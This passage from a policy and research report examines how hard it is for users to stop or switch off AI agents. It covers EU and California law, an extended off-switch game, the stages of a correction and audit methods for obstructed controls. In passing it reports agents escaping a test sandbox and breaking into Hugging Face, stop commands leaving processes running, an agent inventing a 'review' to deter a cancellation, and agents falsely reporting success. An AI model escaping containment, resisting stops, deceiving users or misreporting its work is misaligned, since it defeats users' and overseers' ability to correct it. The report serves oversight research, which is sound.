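| AI Act, Article 14 | December 2, 2027, for listed uses | Does not apply | Breach only if the agent is high-risk |
| California's symmetry rule | March 29, 2023 | Breach if the switch is how users refuse the sale or sharing of data | Does not apply |
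| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposal | Probable breach | Possible breach if the screen shows that the agent has stopped |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposal | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Proposal | Breach only if the switch controls purchases | No clear duty |

The law protects users less against a broken stop button than against a slow menu, although the broken button could do more damage. Ordinary contract law helps a little. Since 2022, EU consumers have had a right to a remedy when a digital service doesn't match its description or isn't fit for its normal purpose, and the failure of a documented stop button would presumably qualify. The usual remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, none of which restores an inbox that an agent has deleted. A provider that never promised a stop button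 also has an easier defence.

### Would detailed rules date too quickly?

Technology companies have argued that Europe needs no new rules. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) blamed the problems on "inconsistent and insufficient enforcement" of existing law. Apple, Google and TikTok made similar arguments in the Commission's consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They have a point about the six-step switch, because the GDPR already covers it when the activity relies on consent. Better enforcement would not help with the broken stop button, since almost no rule covers it.

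A more specific objection is that detailed interface rules go out of date. Microsoft retired Edge's Copilot Mode, along with its single switch, less than a year after introducing it, and OpenClaw changed its list of stop phrases within two days of Summer Yue's post. Counting clicks also makes less sense once users can type "stop working in the background" into a chat box, because that takes one step but may only ask the model to stop, not force it to.

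Article 26 may already have this problem. Under its three options, either the user confirms a contract or nobody does. Claude Code's auto mode has a second model review the agent's actions, and a shopping agent could work the same way. The options would not distinguish a purchase that a careful automatic reviewer had checked from an unchecked one.

Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, summarises the legal scholar Christoph Busch's argument that a law written without agents in mind could be outdated from the start.

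The Commission wants the power to add dark patterns to the banned list through delegated acts, which don't need a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this and would extend the power to the whole list of banned practices, online and offline. This power may conflict with the EU treaties, which allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether a new outright ban counts as an essential part.

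Rules that compare how easy two actions are should last longer than rules that describe a screen. The GDPR dates from 2016, and its requirement that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it works for a spoken command as well as for a checkbox. Lawmakers could similarly require that stopping any agent activity be as easy as starting it, whether or not the activity involves personal data or a purchase. Stop controls would still need a separate standard, because a user may spend ten minutes writing instructions for an agent, and a stop control that took nearly as long would meet the requirement but be too slow to be useful.

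## How small obstacles weaken practical corrigibility

Most of these laws would let a provider put a few extra clicks in front of an off control. Those clicks could keep some users from stopping an agent they want to stop. A small change to a well-known model of shutdown shows why even a perfectly rational user would sometimes give up, and in experiments on websites, an obstacle of a few seconds changed what people did.

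### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues could at best make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have a positive reason to keep the button working. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind that is worth some amount U to the human, who knows U, while the robot can only estimate it. The game has two steps:

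1. The robot chooses. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait.
2. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human stops the action only when U is negative, so by waiting the robot gets the full value of every good action and zero from every bad one. Waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

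Suppose the value of an agent's action, U, is equally likely to be anything from -10 to 10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 2.5 on average, because half of the actions are good, with an average value of 5, and the human stops the rest.

The result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show its passenger a big red off switch. The robot has less reason to wait for the human's decision the more mistakes the human makes, and the surer it is of how much its action is worth to the human.

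### Adding a cost to the switch

Switching the robot off costs the human nothing in this game. The following extension is not from the paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the interface imposes a cost, c, on switching off, which could be time, effort or the loss of an unrelated feature. The user now stops an action only if the loss from it would exceed c. With c = 2 and the same range for U, there are three cases:

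- *U is between 0 and 10 (50 percent of actions).* The action goes ahead, as the user wants.
- *U is between -2 and 0 (10 percent).* The action is unwanted, but stopping it would cost more than it saves, so the user lets it go ahead.
- *U is between -10 and -2 (40 percent).* The user stops the action and pays the cost of 2.

One fifth of unwanted actions therefore go uncorrected, and users spend effort stopping the other four fifths. The average value of having the switch falls from 2.5 to 1.6. Of the 0.9 that users lose, 0.1 comes from the bad actions they let through and 0.8 from the effort of stopping the rest, so a company that counted only uncorrected mistakes would miss most of the harm.

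For any total obstacle size c up to 10, the switch is worth (10 - c)²/40. This value falls fastest when c is near 0, so the first small obstacle reduces it more than a later one of the same size.

The obstacle also makes a user's inaction harder to interpret. In the original game, a user who doesn't intervene approves of the action. With c = 2, one in six actions that users let through is unwanted. A company that trained its agent on what users leave alone would count these unwanted actions as successes.

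If an off switch takes effort to reach, the user will press it only when stopping the robot is worth that effort. A helpful robot therefore still has no reason to bypass the user, but switching itself off can be better than waiting for the user to decide. If the robot predicts that its action will do slight harm, it can't rely on the user to stop it, so it should stop itself more often than it would if the switch were easy to reach.

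Small harms can add up, too. Suppose an agent has a habit that annoys the user every day, and turning it off for good is as much trouble as two days of the annoyance. A user who turns it off comes out ahead by the third day. But a user who compares each day's annoyance with the effort of finding the setting will always postpone it.

Other researchers have added costs to the game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the original game as a special case in which, among other conditions, the human always chooses to oversee. Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns a cost to both asking and overseeing, and gives the robot information the human lacks.

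In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot is preparing to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent. The operator values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at -840, so the expected value is 49 and the operator would let the robot go ahead. The robot predicts this, and asking the operator carries a penalty, so it doesn't ask and probably topples the stack.

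Overseeing carries no penalty in this example, so the operator's lack of information is enough to cause the failure. The operator would intervene only if the chance of a hazard were above 34 percent. By the same calculation, a penalty of 127 for overseeing would raise that threshold to 44 percent. Tong's remedy is for the robot to ask only when it knows of a danger, so that the question serves as a warning. Approval prompts for routine commands make a question less useful as a warning.

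### Five stages of a correction

The inconvenience of stopping an agent explains why people tolerate small harms, but not why Summer Yue, who had every reason to stop OpenClaw, had to run to her computer. Even a determined user has to get through five stages to stop an agent. The chances in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | Example of a failure | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
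|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Google's users could not see that data was still flowing | 0.9 | 90% |
| Finding the control | Microsoft put the plan without Copilot behind "Cancel subscription" | 0.8 | 72% |
| Completing the steps | Some Prime customers left Iliad thinking they had cancelled | 0.8 | 58% |
| The control taking effect | OpenClaw's stop command leaves background processes running | 0.9 | 52% |
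| The setting persisting | Turning Copilot off in Word on one computer leaves it on in the next | 0.9 | 47% |

Each probability is conditional on success at every earlier stage. The 0.8 for finding the control applies only to people who have noticed a problem. The share among all users could differ considerably, because experienced users may be better at both noticing problems and finding settings.

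Each stage in the table fails at most one time in five, but together these failures stop more than half of all corrections. Perfecting any one stage would still leave the overall chance of success below 60 percent. Making the control easy both to find and to use would raise it to 73 percent.

These figures are for a single attempt. A user can retry a failed settings change tomorrow, but may not have time to retry stopping an agent that is deleting email. However, an emergency stop usually doesn't have to persist, so its chance of success would be 52 percent.

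Failures at the last two stages are less common here but harder to detect. About 11 in 100 users would complete all the steps without getting a lasting correction, and many of them would believe they had succeeded.

The figure for noticing may be too high. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or had a defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining confident in their judgment. In earlier interviews, one person said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", but a hidden defect gives the user no such warning.

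A control that works as designed can still take effect too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not help when an agent's actions are irreversible.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) instead divides the problem into whether overseers can act and whether intervening is feasible given the effort, cost and risk. It also covers coordination between overseers, which the five stages leave out. In a company, several people may notice a faulty agent and each assume somebody else will stop it.

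### What a few extra clicks do

The best-known evidence that such obstacles work comes from *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a 2021 paper by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. The researchers told participants they had been signed up for identity-theft protection, which would be free for six months and then cost a monthly fee unless they opted out. The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, and a third saw aggressive ones, including extra screens before they could decline.

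Strahilevitz (2022) later presented the results to California's privacy regulator. In the control group 11 percent accepted, compared with 26 percent in the mild group and 42 percent in the aggressive group. If people who quit the experiment partway through count as refusals, the rates are 11, 25 and 37 percent, which implies that about one in eight people in the aggressive group quit.

These groups saw several dark patterns at once, so the figures don't isolate the effect of obstruction. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested patterns separately in a second experiment and found that obstruction was among the more effective ones.

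Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, doubt that participants in the 2021 study believed they would have to pay, because the price barely affected their choices. In their own experiment, they offered a fictitious investment product to 2,252 people in Britain and sent those who accepted to a realistic payment page. More people accepted at first when refusing was harder, but by the payment page the difference from the control group was no longer statistically significant.

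That result is more encouraging for purchases than for agents, because a later step gives buyers a chance to reconsider. A user who lets an agent work in the background usually sees no payment page afterwards, and the permission takes effect at once.

Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and colleagues then asked whether motivated people could protect themselves. They recruited more than 1,700 participants to sign up for an imitation streaming service with six privacy choices, according to the University of Chicago Law School. They told half to choose the most private settings. Dark patterns, including extra clicks for those who refused, still led many of these people to give up data. *Designed to Deceive*, from the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, adds that this goal gave them some protection, but not enough.

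The most realistic test used cookie banners. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had American volunteers install a browser extension that showed randomly chosen banner designs on the websites they visited. Moving "reject all" behind a settings button cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on sites the researchers picked and by 9.4 points in the volunteers' own browsing. The 2025 version gives these figures as percentages, but a later version (Lin, 2026) gives them as percentage points.

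The extra click added only about four seconds to the roughly seven that people spent, on average, on a plain banner. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had much less effect than the extra click. But in the experiment by Zac and colleagues, a greyed-out "reject" button was the most effective design, so the evidence doesn't establish which kind of dark pattern is strongest.

Farronato and colleagues also found that 52.2 percent of participants thought closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. These people had noticed the banner and done what they thought was necessary, but their refusal had no effect.

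None of these experiments involved stopping an agent. Someone watching an agent delete files will try much harder to stop it than they would to dismiss a cookie banner, so the percentages don't apply to that case. They are more relevant to off controls for minor behaviors, such as reading open tabs, where the user is mildly unhappy and has something else to do.

### When friction protects people

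Some friction is useful because it helps prevent needless stops. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) discusses the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. A needless press can injure the people riding. Similarly, accidentally stopping an agent could leave half of a user's files in one folder and half in another, and accidentally turning it off could erase months of saved instructions.

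How much friction is justified depends on what it prevents. In a hypothetical month, 1,000 people deliberately turn off an agent, and another ten do so by accident and lose two hours of work each. A three-second confirmation would take the first group 50 minutes in total and could save the second group 20 hours. A two-minute process would take the first group 33 hours and prevent few additional accidents. The case for one confirmation page therefore doesn't justify Iliad's four pages.

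Designers can often avoid the tradeoff by separating stopping from deleting. A stop that keeps the agent's work and lets the user resume needs no confirmation, because an accidental press does little damage. Deleting the saved work can be a separate choice with a warning. If stopping midway is dangerous, the agent can first bring the task to a safe state, provided this takes only seconds and the screen shows what is happening.

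*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends "strategic friction", which makes users do some thinking before or during the agent's work. This friction slows the agent, so arguments for it don't support obstruction, which slows the person trying to stop the agent.

People sometimes fail to use even an easy control. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The button was easy to reach and use, but the bystanders did not recognise that they should press it. Agent products may also need to tell users when to stop a task, as well as how.

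### Can't users just uninstall the agent?

Users who can't find the right setting can often remove the whole product, so there is a limit to how much they have to tolerate. A company that loses enough customers this way has a reason to improve its controls. The people who abandoned the 2021 experiment show that some users will leave when refusing becomes tedious.

The limit is high, though. If an agent is worth 50 to its user in the terms of the off-switch game, a rational user will keep it despite any single habit that does less than 50 in harm. The more useful the agent is, the more unwanted behaviour its user will accept. The company also learns little from an uninstall about which habit caused it.

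Uninstalling an agent is a reasonable last resort, but it can't replace a stop control because it may not work quickly or completely. Deleting the Gemini app leaves Gemini in Google's other apps, and an agent that runs on a provider's servers could continue its scheduled tasks after the user deletes the app from a phone. To be sure the agent has stopped, the user would have to cancel those tasks and revoke its access to each account.

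### User control and provider control

Providers keep powers that their customers lack. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can suspend an account, change the model or withdraw the product. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The withdrawal did not require ordinary users to find a setting, and Anthropic restored global access on July 1.

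That power is a poor substitute for a user's own control. Anthropic's withdrawal also cut off people who had nothing to do with the order. Providers usually can't tell that a user's agent is archiving the wrong email, because another user might want the same action. In the off-switch game, the human has the switch because only the human knows U.

Providers can also be slow to notice what their own agents are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The developers of software that runs on the user's computer, such as OpenClaw, may have no way to halt an agent, though the company supplying the model could cut off access to it.

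Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and found no intervention to stop the AI in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. In cases involving agents where someone had an opportunity to intervene, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to do so, not the authority. The 80 percent figure is probably too high for AI problems in general, since people are less likely to report a problem that somebody stopped in time. Still, it gives little reason to assume that a provider will step in when a user can't.

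The objection about catastrophic risk is stronger. A model capable of causing a disaster might copy itself, evade monitoring or act inside a laboratory before it reaches any customer, and a better-placed checkbox would not stop it. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test, where consumer settings were irrelevant. In such cases, laboratory containment, monitoring and the provider's ability to shut down its own systems matter far more than user controls.

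Consumer controls could still help a little, because providers can learn that something may be wrong when users stop an agent or disable a feature. Obstruction removes some of these signals. If many users see an agent exceed its instructions but find it too tedious to intervene, the provider may take their silence for approval and give the next version more freedom. No study has measured how much this matters, so the case for practical corrigibility rests mainly on ordinary harms, such as lost files, unwanted purchases and messages sent in someone's name, which the user is often the first person able to stop.

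## Audit methods that could detect obstructed controls

An outsider can find much of this obstruction with an ordinary account, a screen recorder and a stopwatch. Several kinds of test are needed because users can fail at any of the five stages of a correction, from noticing the problem to getting a setting to last. Counting clicks measures the length of the path to a control, but not whether the control works. Timing a stop button shows whether it works, but only for someone who already knows where it is.

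### Expert walkthroughs

In a walkthrough, a tester opens a new account and turns a feature on, counting every click, typed entry and screen. The tester then turns it off from the same starting screen and compares the two counts to measure the path asymmetry, much as California's symmetry rule requires. The tester should also record misleading labels, offers shown along the way, and buttons that look like the exit but aren't.

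Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, used a careful version of this method to study how Californians ask data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for a copy of their data. One annotator worked through the process on 100 brokers' websites, recording the screen and commenting aloud, and stopped just before submitting each request. For each recording, the researchers judged whether the design violated reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity and, if it did, identified how it obstructed the user.

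Two annotators judged the first 20 websites separately. Their agreement was only 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences, their agreement on the next 20 rose to 0.74. Two people can easily agree that a path has six steps but may disagree about whether the fourth is unreasonable, so an audit should report the number of steps separately from any judgment about whether they are reasonable.

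*Redesigning Trust* (2026) describes making it harder to cancel than to sign up as manipulation of someone who has already decided to leave. An auditor can't establish manipulation by counting steps alone, because the extra step may be a confirmation page that protects saved work.

Walkthroughs miss problems that an expert doesn't have, because the tester knows that the control exists and keeps looking until it turns up. A step count is also a poor measure when the obstacle is a conversation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a simulated case in which a customer has the right to cancel a streaming subscription online immediately. The customer-service agent, running on Llama 3.3 70B, invents a "brief review" of the account and suggests keeping the subscription for another billing cycle, all on one screen. A tester would have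 to save the transcript, compare each claim with the company's actual policy, and repeat the conversation many times, because the model may answer differently each time.

### Crawling thousands of websites

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically. The best-known crawl for dark patterns is the one that Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, ran on shopping websites:

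1. They started with 361,102 popular websites and used software to pick out 19,455 English-language shops.
2. A crawler found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of these websites.
3. A second crawler acted like a shopper. It chose a size or colour, put the product in the cart and went to the checkout, saving text, screenshots and network traffic. In a trial on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on 66.
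4. Software divided the pages into about 13 million pieces of text, removed duplicates and sorted the rest into 10,277 groups of similar wording.
5. A researcher picked out 1,768 groups that might contain dark patterns, and the team examined those, going back to the websites for context.

"Dark Patterns at Scale", a study of about 11,000 shopping websites, found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them, or about 11 percent. Only 31 were subscriptions that were hard to cancel. That count is weak evidence of how common such subscriptions were, because the crawler never bought anything and so had no subscription to cancel. It could only find cases that a website's text disclosed, such as a discount club whose terms of service said that members had to phone to cancel.

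The same limit applies to AI agents, whose controls are usually behind a login or inside an app. A crawler could collect thousands of help pages and count the steps they describe, which would be an easy way to choose products for closer testing. But like the AI Agent Index, it would check documents without testing the products themselves.

### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can log in, read an unfamiliar menu and fill in a form, so it can reach pages that a simple crawler can't. Sun and colleagues built an agent on GPT-5 and sent it to 456 data brokers' websites to look for eight kinds of dark pattern. On the 100 websites that human annotators had already judged, the agent found 74 percent of the dark patterns the annotators had found, and 88 percent of those it reported matched their judgments.

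The agent did best on added steps, the pattern closest to path asymmetry. It found 91 percent of these cases, and 95 percent of its reports of them were correct. It found only 40.5 percent of the cases of hidden information, which often require comparing several pages or opening a collapsed section. An agent like this would be fairly good at counting the steps to an off control, but it could easily miss that a help page didn't mention the control.

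Telling the agent that it was an auditor made it less accurate, because it reported more dark patterns that weren't there. Adding worked examples to its instructions raised its accuracy from 64 to 84 percent. But the researchers based many of those examples on the 100 websites they used for the test, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of product.

The agent also overstated how often it finished. It reported success on 95 percent of the first 100 websites and 89 percent of the other 356, but further checks lowered these figures to 87 and 79 percent. About half of the failures came from technical faults such as crashes, or from security measures such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. In another 10 percent, the agent couldn't find the request process.

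Sun and colleagues left all of these websites out of their estimate of how common dark patterns were. That makes sense for measuring the agent's judgment, but a process that an agent can't find may be the most obstructed of all. An audit should list such products as unfinished and have a person try them.

False reports of success are a bigger problem when the agent has to cancel something. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated cancellations. In the obstructed versions, the platform tried to shame the user, offered a discount or a pause, and added an exit survey. Nine models cancelled every time. In 184 of the 440 failed attempts, the agent told the user that it had succeeded. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, produced 108 of these false reports, so the problem may be much rarer in stronger models.

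The user's wording also mattered. When the user ruled out offers in advance, no model accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three models accounted for nearly all of these. An auditor's instructions should therefore say that the subscription must end and that a pause doesn't count. Someone should then check the account page rather than rely on the agent's report.

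### Agents that fall for the designs they audit

Three benchmarks measure how easily dark patterns mislead web agents. For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) combined 600 generated tasks with 100 from real websites, which they saved so that every agent saw the same pages. They tested 200 people and models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted dark patterns into 55 live shopping and service websites, then tested five agents and 29 people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* introduced TrickyArena, a test site with an imitation shop, news site, streaming service and health portal, where researchers can turn 14 dark patterns on or off. The study ran six agents through 88 scenarios three times each.

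| Benchmark | How often agents fell for a dark pattern | How often people did | Results for obstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECEPTICON, generated tasks | 60 to 79 percent | 31 percent | Agents 86 to 100 percent, people 44 percent |
| SusBench | 32 to 38 percent | 33 percent | Not tested |
| TrickyArena | 12 to 72 percent, average 41 | Not tested | Agents 13 to 94 percent, average 52 |

The benchmarks had different results on whether dark patterns mislead agents more often than people. They tested different patterns, and SusBench left out obstruction, which misled agents most often in the other two. Agents' susceptibility to obstruction is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to audit off controls. However, the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, well behind those on sale in late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

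Better models alone may not solve the problem. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and the rate at which dark patterns succeeded rose from 38.5 percent for the smallest to 73.7 percent for the largest. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed a pop-up promoting a particular air fryer. With a small reasoning budget, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and picked another product. With a large one, it later reconsidered the pop-up as a possible sign of quality and bought the air fryer.

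Liu found the opposite: larger models followed the user's wishes more faithfully. One possible reason is that weak agents often fail before a dark pattern can affect them. In TrickyArena, the agents that completed the fewest tasks were among the least likely to fall for dark patterns, and recordings showed some getting stuck or giving up before they reached one. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL completed 12 percent of its tasks, compared with 39 percent for the largest. An auditor that reports no dark patterns may not have got far enough to encounter any.

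An automated auditor should check both screenshots of a page and its code. In SusBench, agents that used only screenshots avoided 66 percent of pop-up advertisements, while those that also read the code avoided at least 93 percent, probably because the code revealed a faint close button. The screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, since the others sometimes missed the small "Advertisement" label above the button.

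Defences give agents partial protection against dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues found that a second model that pointed out dark patterns made them 28.6 percent less effective on average, compared with 12 percent for a warning in the prompt. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained a model to approve or reject each click and reported a 53.8 percent reduction. With one agent, a small version of this checker eliminated deceptive clicks but lowered task completion from 43.5 to 35.5 percent because it also blocked legitimate clicks. A larger version let a few deceptive clicks through but raised completion to 58 percent.

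An agent's recorded mistakes can be useful evidence in an audit. Guo and colleagues suggest using agents as rough stand-ins for people because both made similar mistakes in their study, but they warn that agents don't get tired or emotional. An audit could have a protected agent and an unprotected one try to use the same off control. If only the protected agent finishes, the design is probably misleading, and a person should look at the page where the unprotected agent went wrong. If neither finishes, the cause could be obstruction or a technical fault.

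### Timed tasks with ordinary users

User tests show whether a control works for someone who isn't looking for a flaw. The tester gives participants a goal in everyday words, such as "stop it from reading your other tabs", without naming the setting. Participants say when they think they have finished, and the tester checks the product's actual state. The main results are how many participants succeed, how long they take, and how many wrongly believe they have succeeded, which can't be learned by counting steps.

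Participants shouldn't know what the test is about. Guo and colleagues presented their test as a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 of the 29 participants thought the inserted dark patterns came from the websites. Several said afterwards that they usually dismissed such patterns by reflex, without reading them. People who knew the purpose would have read more carefully, which would have made the design look better than it was.

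Tests with few participants give only rough estimates of the failure rate. If 5 of 20 participants fail to turn a feature off, the true rate could be from about 9 to 49 percent. A test this small can reveal a serious problem, but it can't show whether a redesign has made the problem slightly worse.

### Checking what continues, and what comes back

To test what an off control covers, the tester records the product's network traffic during a fixed routine, such as opening ten web pages and receiving five emails. The tester then turns the feature off, repeats the routine and compares the recordings. Planted information makes the comparison easier. Liu gave each simulated user invented personal details so that any leak would be recognisable. Someone testing an email agent could put an unused web address in a message and check whether anything visits it while the agent is off.

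Recording network traffic with the setting off could have revealed part of the problem with Google's Web & App Activity control. It would have shown that other companies' apps still sent data to Google, but not what Google did with it. Agents that run on a provider's servers are even harder to audit this way. If the server already has access to a mailbox, it can read new messages without sending anything through the user's computer. An auditor could plant a web address in a message and watch for visits. A visit would prove that something had opened the message, but the lack of one wouldn't prove that the message had gone unread.

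To test whether settings persist, the tester records every AI setting and the product's version number, installs the next update, restarts the product and compares the settings with the record. The test is worth repeating on a second device and after a change of subscription plan. New features that arrive switched on should go on a separate list, since they don't reset a choice the user had already made.

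Repeated visits can also expose false claims that a single visit would not. Every four hours for five days, Mathur and colleagues returned to websites with changing messages. Of the 393 countdown timers they had found, 157 were deceptive because the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer continued after time ran out.

### Timing the stop

A stop test needs a harmless task made of many small actions, such as deleting 500 test emails one at a time. The tester starts the agent, waits for a random interval and sends the stop command from the device a user would probably have at hand. The log should record when the last action happened and how many actions came after the command. The tester repeats this under harder conditions, for instance from a phone, after a very long conversation, or with several helpers running.

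LiteAgent, a tool made by the TrickyArena team, could do some of the recording. It logs each click, scroll and keystroke in a browser, with the time since the previous one, and records video of the session. The team didn't use it to test stop controls. It wouldn't record an agent deleting email through a direct connection to the mail service, so the tester would also need the mail server's log.

An audit should report both the stop latency and the number of actions the agent takes after the stop command, because latency alone can mislead. An agent that sends five messages in the second before it stops may do a lot of harm, even though it stops sooner than one that harmlessly takes five seconds to finish typing a sentence.

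OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Detecting a problem can take longer. In August, TechSpot reported that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if staff couldn't rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. These figures concern OpenAI's internal systems, not the stop button in ChatGPT or Codex. No provider appears to publish a comparable figure for a consumer agent, although providers could easily measure one from their own logs.

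### An audit of an invented agent

The table shows invented results for the browser agent from the discussion of legal duties. That agent can keep working in the background after its user closes the window. The tester also gave it access to a test mailbox.

| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Path asymmetry | Count the steps to turn background activity on and off | 6 to 1 |
| Success by ordinary users | Give 20 people three minutes each to turn it off | 15 succeed, 5 fail, and 2 of those 5 think they have succeeded |
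| Activity with the switch off | Record traffic and watch planted addresses for a day | None detected |
| Stop latency | Press "Stop" 60 times while the agent deletes test emails | 0 seconds in 42 tests, up to 2 seconds in 15, up to 7 seconds in 3 |
| Actions after the stop | Count deletions in the mail server's log | None in 42 tests, one in 15, four in 3 |
| Persistence | Turn the feature off and check it after each of three updates | Still off after the first and third, on again after the second |

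The agent made an average of 0.45 deletions after a stop (27 in 60 tests), but in three tests the user would have lost four emails, perhaps because the agent had already sent several deletions at once. The report should give the worst result along with the average, because the average alone could make the problem look harmless. If the agent kept deleting at that pace for 35 seconds, the time in OpenAI's internal figure, it would delete about 20 emails.

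Suppose the tester had decided beforehand that a stop fails if the agent is still acting ten seconds later. All 60 tests succeeded by that standard, but the failure rate isn't necessarily zero. If each stop fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. With a failure rate of 5 percent, that chance is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6 percent. The chance is exactly 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup>, or about 4.9 percent.

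After about 60 tests without a failure, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. If 10,000 users each pressed the button once, nearly 500 of those stops could still fail. When no test fails, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 299 tests without a failure, which is tedious by hand but easy for a script.

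The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Summer Yue's agent had worked for weeks on a small inbox before it failed on a large one, and another thousand runs on the small inbox might not have revealed the problem. Sixty tests spread over different devices, tasks and mailbox sizes would be more informative than 299 identical ones, even though they give a looser limit.

Three updates are far too few to estimate how often settings change back. Even if the feature had stayed off every time, the same formula would give an upper limit of 63 percent for the chance of a reset at each update. The one reset in the table still shows that the setting doesn't always persist.

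### Telling a defect from deception

The tester now knows that the second update turned background activity back on, but not whether the provider intended this. Checking more settings might not help, because if the defaults all favour the provider, an accidental reset to defaults would move every setting in the provider's favour, just as a deliberate change could.

Complexity is weak evidence that an off control is deceptive rather than badly designed. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) suggests that deceptive patterns are often more elaborate than ordinary bad design. But a six-step path to an off control can result from years of adding menus, while turning a setting back on after the user disables it may take one line of code.

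An auditor can sometimes tell from a product's code whether a message is false. Mathur and colleagues found shopping websites that used a random number generator, not a real count, to show how many people were looking at a product. But the code doesn't always show who knew the message was false. Of the 17 websites with false low-stock messages, eight used software from other companies, and some shop owners may not have understood how it produced the numbers.

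The provider's response is still the best guide to the cause of the reset. The tester can report the reset with the date, version number and a recording, then test the next few updates. If the provider fixes the fault promptly and restores the choices of everyone affected, the reset was most likely a defect. If it keeps telling users that their settings persist while the resets continue, it is knowingly misinforming them, whatever caused the first reset. The six-step path to an accurately labelled switch is easier to classify because it is commercial friction if the provider benefits from the extra steps.

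A regulator can go further by demanding the company's internal experiments. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon suggests what to request:

1. Every version of the control that the company tested, with dates and screenshots.
2. The measure that decided which version won, and the results for each.
3. Complaints and research showing whether users understood the control.
4. The messages or minutes in which someone chose the final design.

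Records like these can show whether a company noticed that a design confused people and kept it anyway, and can help distinguish unplanned drift from a deliberate redesign. For the invented agent, a regulator might ask how many people opened the settings page for background activity, left without changing anything and came back the next day. A high number would suggest that people wanted to turn background activity off but couldn't work out how.

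This method depends on an investigation and on the company having kept records. Outside researchers usually can't demand such documents, and the public may see only a redacted version. A small developer may never have run an experiment, and if a coding model generated the settings menu, there may be no record of anyone discussing the design. In that case, even full access might not show that anyone knew about the problem before the tester reported it. The audit should then keep the reset marked "undetermined" until the provider responds, but it can still report the reset and ask for a fix.
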